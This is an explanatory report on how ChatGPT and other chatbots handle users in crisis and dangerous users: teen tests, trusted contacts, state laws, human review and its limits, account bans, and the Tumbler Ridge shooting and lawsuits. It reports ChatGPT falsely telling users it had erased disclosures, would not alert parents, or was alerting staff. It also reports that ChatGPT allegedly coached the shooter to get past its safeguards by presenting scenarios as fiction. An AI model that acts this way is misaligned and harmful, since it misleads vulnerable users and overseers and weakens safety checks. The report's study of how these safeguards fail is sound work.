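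The testers also ran the same 201 crisis prompts before and after the launch, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

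The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% for depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Almost every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. The questions that disappeared included ones that could establish whether a teenager was in immediate danger.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause the decline. Testers also ran some prompts in sequences, so a reply without a hotline number may have followed one that included it. Repeating the number in every reply could teach a teenager to ignore it. Common Sense Media itself raises that concern, because ChatGPT gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that did not call for them.

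The replies themselves were often good. Clinicians praised ChatGPT for refusing to help a teenager hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and for repeatedly advising her to tell her mother and see a doctor. The testers found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm. Their main criticism was that it did not reliably involve anyone else.

Other companies have had similar problems. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all consistently missed signs of mental health conditions in young people, although they had improved at handling explicit statements about suicide.

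### Trusted contacts for adults

Adults had no equivalent of the parental notice until May 7, 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, a feature it had announced earlier that year. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the situation, ideally in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, with advice on how to help.

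The warning lets the user speak to the contact first, which may be easier than explaining an unexpected alert. It also lets someone who does not want help deny that anything is wrong before the contact calls.

The next step depends on the contact. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask the user directly about suicide, citing research that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. If they cannot reach the user, it advises them to try another route or another trusted person, and to call the emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate. Contacts have to judge the danger without seeing the conversation, although the reviewers who sent the alert knew more about it.

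Few users may know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter's editor or to several other users she asked. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either, and when she asked ChatGPT's voice assistant about it, the assistant suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who show distress while typing. The company described adoption as good but gave no number.

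A crisis is a poor time to set up a trusted contact, because the contact still has to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

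Those participants already belonged to support groups, and people who have told nobody may feel differently. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others. She doubted that a chatbot could help someone overcome that belief, but saw the feature as another opportunity for human support.

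NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She died before the trusted contact feature existed. A notice might have reached her family, but only if she had been willing to name one of them as a contact.

### What California and New York require

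California's Senate Bill 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. A company may offer one only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish it on its website.

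If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also give a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that the user should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

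New York's law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires chatbot operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when the chatbot detects them. Operators must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law does not require operators to report referrals annually.

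New York defines a companion more narrowly than California does, as a system that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant such as ChatGPT fits California's definition more easily.

Both laws require referral to a helpline, but neither requires a company to notify a parent, a trusted contact or the emergency services. California's annual reports will make referrals easier to count, but an unnecessary referral in a chat about ADHD could count the same as one that reaches a suicidal user. The total also leaves out people the chatbot should have referred but did not.

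The rule on breaks leaves another gap. Common Sense Media's testers, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, saw no reminders during three-hour sessions split across several chats. The test cannot establish whether such a session legally counts as one continuing interaction.

### People a notice cannot reach or may endanger

A parent can receive a notice only through a linked account. If 30% of teenagers in crisis had a linked account and OpenAI detected 80% of their crises, parents would hear about 24% of all the crises. Perfect detection would raise that to only 30%. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gives no figures. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand or adopt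 them.

Another weak point is that a teenager can register as an adult. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would predict users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss and when they are active. The company says it applies the under-18 experience when it is unsure of a user's age. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age through an outside verification service.

Common Sense Media tested this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT sometimes correctly gave the user's age as 13, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. The system may need more than a week of activity, which would make it more accurate but leave new users unprotected. Still, an explicit statement that the user is 13 should at least trigger an age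 check.

If OpenAI mistakes a linked teenager for someone 18 or older, it ends the link the family set up and stops the notices. It tells both the parent and the teenager, so an attentive family can correct the mistake, but the teenager has to accept a new invitation before the notices can resume.

Notifying a parent can endanger some teenagers. A tester posing as a 14-year-old with an abusive father wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. OpenAI's help page describes no alternative for a teenager whose linked parent is the threat, and unlinking the accounts triggers a message to the same parent. In August 2025 the company was considering whether to let teenagers name a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight. A school counsellor or another relative could then receive the notice, though a parent who had to approve the choice might still block it.

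Users who expect a notice may also hide their distress or move to a chatbot that does not send one. How often this happens is unknown, and it would be hard to measure because users who stop disclosing their distress would disappear from the company's figures, making the feature look more successful.

ChatGPT has also made it easier to take back a disclosure. A tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked the chatbot not to tell anyone. ChatGPT recommended speaking to an adult but replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

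On another linked account, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old character that it would not contact the parents, although parental notices were turned on. A teenager who believes this may tell the chatbot more than they otherwise would, then learn from a parent that the promise was false. ChatGPT had given Allan Brooks the opposite false assurance, that it was alerting staff.

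## Human review of flagged conversations, 2025 to 2026

A trained reviewer looks at each case before OpenAI alerts a parent or a trusted contact. Reviewers also read conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm someone else. OpenAI described this work briefly in August 2025 and in more detail in April 2026.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint from the New York Times, reports that earlier in 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. This may help explain why there was no known response to the hundreds of messages in Adam Raine's chats that scored as self-harm content.

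### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI first uses classifiers and reasoning models to examine what users write and how they behave, along with blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching computes a short fingerprint of a file and compares it with those of known illegal material. It makes few mistakes, but it works only for material that someone has already catalogued, such as images of child abuse. Nobody has a catalogue of the sentences people write before an attack, so for violence the company relies on systems that estimate risk.

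After the August announcement, the German technology site heise online asked OpenAI whether it scans every chat, including those of paying customers and of users who do not let the company train on their conversations. OpenAI had not answered when the site published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The April description mentions no exemption for either group.

Users can also report content, and OpenAI says it aims to review these reports as quickly as possible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this route with an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* gives the result in its title. The test covered only 20 reports, so the true response rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 25%. OpenAI promises to tell people about any action only "as appropriate", so staff may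 have read some of the reports without replying, but a child who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone has read her report.

Once the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained person reads it in context. According to OpenAI's April description, that context includes the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. Reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information. Context can make a message more or less alarming. An apparent threat may be dialogue from a novel, while Adam Raine's last photograph was alarming only alongside his earlier messages.

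The reviewer can dismiss the case or give it a low priority. If the user has broken the rules, OpenAI chooses a sanction based on legal requirements, the severity of the violation and whether the user has broken the rules before. The limited number of cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria.

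With structured criteria, investigators ask the same questions about every user, which should make their decisions more consistent. The April post does not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence staff need before they treat a case as urgent. That judgement was central to the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada.

Users can appeal a sanction, but appeals correct only false positives. When a reviewer wrongly dismisses a dangerous case, the user has no reason to complain, and the possible victim doesn't know the case existed.

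The April process also has a gap that better staffing would not close. Reviewers decide whether a user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence. Allan Brooks had done nothing of the kind. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) ran OpenAI's own safety tools on Brooks's chats, and the messages they repeatedly flagged came from ChatGPT. A reviewer who applied the published questions correctly could have dismissed his case. To catch a case like his, reviewers would also have to ask whether the chatbot was harming the user, and they would need a way to report the answer to the people who train the model.

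### What other companies publish

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes specially trained versions of Claude that act as classifiers during conversations. It also describes a method that summarises individual conversations and then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose behaviour looks harmful only in aggregate, such as those running an automated influence campaign. Anthropic's privacy terms in 2025 allowed it to keep conversations its systems had flagged as violations for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven.

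In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini apps, Google warned users that human reviewers, including some who work for outside firms, read a portion of chats, and advised them not to enter confidential information. Google separated the reviewed chats from users' accounts and kept them for up to three years. Microsoft let some business customers of its Azure OpenAI service apply to switch off the storage and human review that it otherwise used to monitor for abuse.

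Users can learn more from these documents about how long a company keeps a chat than about how well the review works. None of them includes the number of reviewers, how long reviewers take to get to a flag, or the share of flags that turn out to be right.

### A hypothetical week of flags

Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's billion weekly users are dangerous, or one in 100,000. A classifier that flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would correctly flag 9,000 people and wrongly flag about a million.

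If *p* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless users it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Of the 1,008,990 flagged conversations, 9,000, or about 0.9%, would be dangerous. A reviewer would read about 111 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. If each reviewer handled 500 a week, the company would need just over 2,000 reviewers to read them all in a week.

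The first row of the table shows this case. The other rows show what might happen if the company raised the score at which the same classifier flags a user. Their error rates are also invented.

| Dangerous users caught | Harmless users wrongly flagged | Flags per week | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,008,990 | 0.9% | 2,018 | 1,000 |
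| 60% | 0.01% | 105,999 | 5.7% | 212 | 4,000 |
| 30% | 0.001% | 13,000 | 23% | 26 | 7,000 |

The strictest setting needs only 26 reviewers, and their work would look far more productive because nearly a quarter of the cases they read are real. But it misses 7,000 dangerous people a week, more than any other setting. A company that judged its system by how often reviewers agreed with the flags would still prefer this setting.

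For half of its flags to be correct while it catches 90% of dangerous users, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 111,000 harmless users. An easier way to shorten the queue is to have a second, slower model read every flagged case before a person does. If that model kept 90% of the dangerous cases and 2% of the harmless ones, about 28,100 cases would remain, 29% of them dangerous, and 56 reviewers could handle them. The number of dangerous users missed would rise from 1,000 to 1,900. OpenAI lists reasoning models among its detection tools but does not say whether it uses them this way.

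The calculation assumes that the second model's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both mistake the same violent novel for a plan, the second removes fewer false alarms than calculated. In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an AI judge was weakest on the problems it could not solve alone, which is a reason to expect some overlap in the two models' mistakes.

In practice, a company does not know how many dangerous users it has missed. In the first row of the table, the 1,000 missed users are among about 999 million unflagged users. Reviewers who picked from this group at random would have to read the chats of about a million people to find one. The company therefore learns about its misses mostly through complaints, lawsuits and news of attacks, which leave out every case in which nobody connected the harm to a chatbot.

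Even doctors can miss a chatbot's role in a patient's illness. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a story from The Observer, describes a British sign-maker called Jim who stopped sleeping during long conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. He entered a psychiatric unit in April 2025, but it took months for anyone to link his condition to the chatbot. The hospital had let him keep his devices, and he went on using Grok there. Jim's doctors could observe him but didn't see his chats, while a human reviewer sees only the chats, so both work with incomplete information.

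According to the same story, members of OpenAI's council on well-being do not know how the company estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. One of them told The Observer that more information would be welcome. If the company's advisers cannot see how it detects such users, outsiders have little chance of working out *s* and *f* for the real system.

### Reading time and backlog

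A reviewer who handles 500 cases in a 40-hour week has just under five minutes for each, enough to read about 1,200 words at 250 words a minute. Brooks's million-word conversation would take about 67 hours to read, so a reviewer would have seen roughly a thousandth of it.

Safeguards weaken most in long conversations, which are also the ones a person can't read in full, so someone or something has to choose the passages to review. If software does this, it determines both which cases reach a reviewer and what the reviewer sees of them. The reviewer will then find it hard to correct a mistake if the evidence for it was left out.

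Models may be able to help with this, because they can read long conversations more easily than people can. In simulations by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as a conversation grew more delusional. Nicholls told The Observer that more context made them better at recognising a user in crisis. Other models in the test validated the delusions, so a company would have to choose carefully which model reads its queue. The test measured how the chatbots replied to a user, and a model that replies well may still be poor at ranking a million cases.

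Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, who did this work, used to feel as though she read people's diaries for a living.

A tiny group could not handle anywhere near the number of cases in the first row of the table. OpenAI must flag far fewer cases, use software to sort out most of them, or leave some unread for too long. The company says reviewers can give a case a low priority, which allows for the last of these.

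Even a small shortage of staff causes a growing delay. Suppose the company in the example had 1,900 reviewers instead of 2,018, a shortfall of about 6%. They could read 950,000 cases a week, so the backlog would grow by about 59,000 a week. After ten weeks it would reach 590,000 cases, and a new flag would wait more than four days if staff read them in order. OpenAI aims to review a possible notice to a trusted contact in under an hour.

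When reviewers read the most serious cases first, some of those cases have only a short wait. But the classifier's score then sets the order, so a dangerous user's conversation may wait indefinitely if it scores low. A suicide warning may be useless if it arrives after three days, as one notice did in Common Sense Media's tests for unknown reasons.

The work can also harm reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay moderators in the United States $52 million to settle a lawsuit over psychological injuries from the material they had to view. Chat reviewers mostly read text, which may be easier than watching videos, but they follow one person's distress at length and usually don't learn what happened next. This harm also makes the review worse when experienced reviewers leave, because the process relies on their judgement.

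### How well people check a machine's work

Decades of research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, give reasons to doubt that human reviewers are good at catching a classifier's mistakes. Yet companies present human review as the safeguard against those mistakes.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the volunteers who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Volunteers with the aid also followed some of its wrong instructions, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

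Expertise and training do not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial was small, and the doctors had no colleague to consult. But they had about 12 minutes per case, more than twice as long as a reviewer in the example above.

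The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Requiring some participants to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, while participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The effect of extra work matters for review teams because escalating a case usually takes longer than dismissing it. If a reviewer has to write a report for each escalation and meet a quota of 500 cases, the easiest way to keep up is to dismiss the doubtful ones.

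People in these experiments trusted the machine too much, but a reviewer whose queue is 99% false alarms may learn to trust it too little. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looking for a tool in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a chat is different from scanning a picture, so the 30% miss rate may not carry over, but 1% is close to the share of real cases in the hypothetical queue.

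If reviewers there also missed 30%, they would dismiss 2,700 of the 9,000 dangerous users the classifier had caught. Including the 1,000 the classifier missed, 3,700 dangerous users would be overlooked, or 37% of the total, compared with 10% for the classifier alone.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. In his view the policies also do harm, because having a person involved makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to whoever was meant to check it. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of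 oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

Green wrote about government, but his demand for evidence applies equally to a company that bans users or reports them to the police. His criticism does not mean a company should drop human review. Suppose the hypothetical reviewers miss 30% of dangerous users and wrongly escalate 1% of harmless ones. They would escalate 6,300 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 39% of the people escalated would be dangerous, compared with 0.9% of those flagged. Even mediocre review would spare 990,000 harmless people from a mistaken sanction. The roughly 10,000 harmless people still escalated are a good reason to investigate further before any drastic step.

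A company could measure its reviewers' errors directly. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices them. A chatbot company could do the same with invented conversations. In the example, adding 10,000 of them a week would occupy 20 reviewers and raise the share of dangerous-looking cases from 0.9% to 1.9%, which might also help reviewers stay alert. The invented conversations would have to be realistic, because reviewers who could recognise them would pass the test without improving at the job.

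Such tests would also show whether a person is doing the checking at all. 404 Media found that some contractors who reviewed AI outputs for OpenAI had used AI tools to do it, despite explicit bans. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) reports that they were fired or removed from their projects. These contractors were rating replies to improve the model, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's safety reviewers have done the same. But any job that combines quotas with repetitive reading creates a similar temptation, and a case that a reviewer pastes into a chatbot is being checked by AI again.

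### The privacy of reviewed chats

When a false positive reaches a reviewer, a stranger reads a harmless person's private conversation. In the example, this happens to about a million people a week. If the classifier's mistakes were spread randomly across users, each harmless user would have a 5% chance of having a conversation read within a year, or 0.5% with the threshold in the second row of the table. In practice, the mistakes would repeatedly affect the same people, such as novelists, victims of abuse and nurses.

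Companies also have people read chats to improve their models. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review for this purpose.

| | Safety review | Project Lily |
|---|---|---|
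| Why someone reads the chat | Software or a user has flagged a possible danger or violation | The chat may help improve ChatGPT's replies |
| What the reader judges | The user's conduct and the risk of harm | The quality of the chatbot's reply |
| Who reads it | Trained reviewers with limited access to user information | Hundreds of contractors, who do not see usernames |
| What can follow | A dismissal, a sanction or a deeper investigation | Changes to the model through training |

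OpenAI must be able to trace a chat in safety review to an account so that it can warn or ban the user. Project Lily doesn't require that link, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a chat. The company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that contractors can learn more about a user from summaries drawn from ChatGPT's memory, even after OpenAI has removed the username. Details such as a person's job, town and illness may together be enough to identify them.

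ChatGPT users can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but IBTimes UK reports that doing so does not remove chats that were already eligible for review. Many people would probably turn it off sooner if they knew about the contractors. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

Project Lily is easier to justify than one would guess from the secrecy around it. Internal documents that 404 Media saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Safety review, as OpenAI describes it, could leave both faults in place for every user. The company could get many of the same ratings from volunteers or invented conversations, with less intrusion on privacy, but people who know that someone will read their chats are unlikely to write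 as Brooks or Raine did.

Consent is easier to arrange for this kind of reading than for safety review, because a dangerous user could refuse safety review. In Europe, the company may have to tell users about the reading whether or not it asks for their consent. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the duty to inform users rests with the company that collects their data. By that reasoning, hiding usernames from the contractors would not exempt OpenAI from telling users that the contractors exist.

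## Account bans and the Tumbler Ridge case, June 2025 to 2026

If a reviewer concludes that a user has broken the rules badly enough, the company can ban the account. A ban is the strongest step it can take against one user without telling anyone else. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of someone who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

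### How a company closes an account

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list the grounds on which users can lose access. These include threats, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get around safeguards, but also academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and training a rival model on OpenAI's output. The company also reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so it can act before establishing that someone broke a particular rule.

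OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also sets approval requirements for intermediaries, platforms that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. This could make bans harder to get around, because someone banned from ChatGPT might otherwise reach the same models through such a platform.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service as reasons for banning an account. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break the rules. Developers who build products on Claude get warnings based on the level of violations across their whole account, so a few of a product's users can put everyone's access at risk.

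Some suspensions are temporary. OpenAI plans to pause accounts after ChatGPT ends several chats over violence, and Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing. When OpenAI finds an offence that warrants a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the same person's other accounts and try to detect and block new ones.

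A company can look for a banned user's new account by comparing details such as phone numbers, payment cards and devices. OpenAI's public description doesn't say which details it uses, which is sensible because evaders would change them. Matching only on phone numbers misses anyone who gets a new number, but matching on a device or home network can also flag relatives who share it.

A banned OpenAI user can appeal by email or through the support service. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" give users details and reasons, so a user might not learn which message caused the ban. Anthropic's users appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. They can delete the account or export their data from the same screen, though Anthropic may restrict what they can retrieve, depending on the violation.

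### Eleven million bans in six months

Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures every six months. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and later editions of the same page, now called *System Trust and Reporting*, from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. No AI Lockout, a campaign against unfair bans, reproduces the company's appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
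|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026, to about 63,000 a day. Reading each case for five minutes would take more than 5,000 hours a day, so software probably makes most of these decisions.

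Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. The increase could come from automated sign-ups, users in unsupported countries, more customers, stricter rules or more mistakes. The higher success rate of appeals is consistent with more mistakes, but a more lenient appeals team would also raise it. One person can also hold many accounts. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the total about how many dangerous people lost access.

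The number of wrongful bans is also unknown, because users did not appeal about 96.5% of the bans in early 2026. If all of those bans were correct, only the reversed bans would be wrongful, or 0.4% of the total. If they were mistaken as often as the appealed bans, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. The true number is probably between these two estimates, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but some of them give up or never see the appeal form.

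OpenAI's figures are harder to use. The headline numbers in its *Trust & transparency* cover government requests for data and reports of child exploitation, but don't include a total for banned accounts. The company files more detailed data under EU law, but it records warnings in the same category as suspensions of service, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. One piece of content can also produce several recorded actions, so the category's total doesn't show how many accounts OpenAI suspended.

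### What OpenAI accepts about Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the June 2025 decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers to determine whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

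An earlier company statement, which The Standard quotes, put the threshold at a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", with "or" where the letter has "and". A credible plan that was not imminent would meet the statement's threshold but not the letter's. OpenAI may have worded one of them loosely, but outsiders can't tell which test its staff applied.

CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed that staff considered a referral. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it.

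The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the attack. She killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. When the shooter's name became public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting returning violators had missed. It also reported that account to the police.

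O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since changed its criteria and would report the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and OpenAI took into account that a dangerous user might never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.

The letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so it may have begun before the attack. In the letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning violators, and periodic checks of the scores at which automated systems flag possible violence. It did not promise to recheck accounts it had already banned, and new criteria help with an old case only if staff reopen it.

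In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter to the community, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account (Michigan Public, 2026). The apology doesn't establish who made the decision not to alert police or whether the company is legally liable.

### The lawsuits and what they allege

The parents of a critically wounded girl alleged in a March lawsuit that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (The Associated Press, 2026). On April 29 victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), lists claims of negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these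 new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (*Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

The province filed its own suit on September 21. It seeks compensation for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

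The most serious dispute is over who decided not to call the police. Bond (2026) reports both sides in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it.

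That complaint makes the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision, and denied that public relations had influenced it. The province also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Dozens of complaints now contain similar claims, but many may rely on accounts from the same few people. Internal records or sworn testimony would be much better evidence.

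The parties also disagree about how ChatGPT behaved. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two investigations by the magazine Mother Jones, which reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional, and that it praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed.

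OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counts over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT in her chats and at least 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. Both sides could be right about what the chats contain because, as in the Raine case, a count of good replies does not show what the other replies said. A total of 1,800 refusals is also a warning about a user. The reported total is not broken down by account, but if many of the refusals came from her second account, OpenAI's systems had many chances to notice someone the company had already banned.

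OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the chat logs sealed. On December 3 she refused to seal them wholesale, noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for this. She allowed narrow redactions, including for guidance on making weapons, and left the parties to negotiate over the complete logs. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues." As of early December, the court had not ruled on liability.

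OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. In September it argued that they belonged in British Columbia, according to Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It also argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. OpenAI filed this motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

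### Why the ban did not contain the danger

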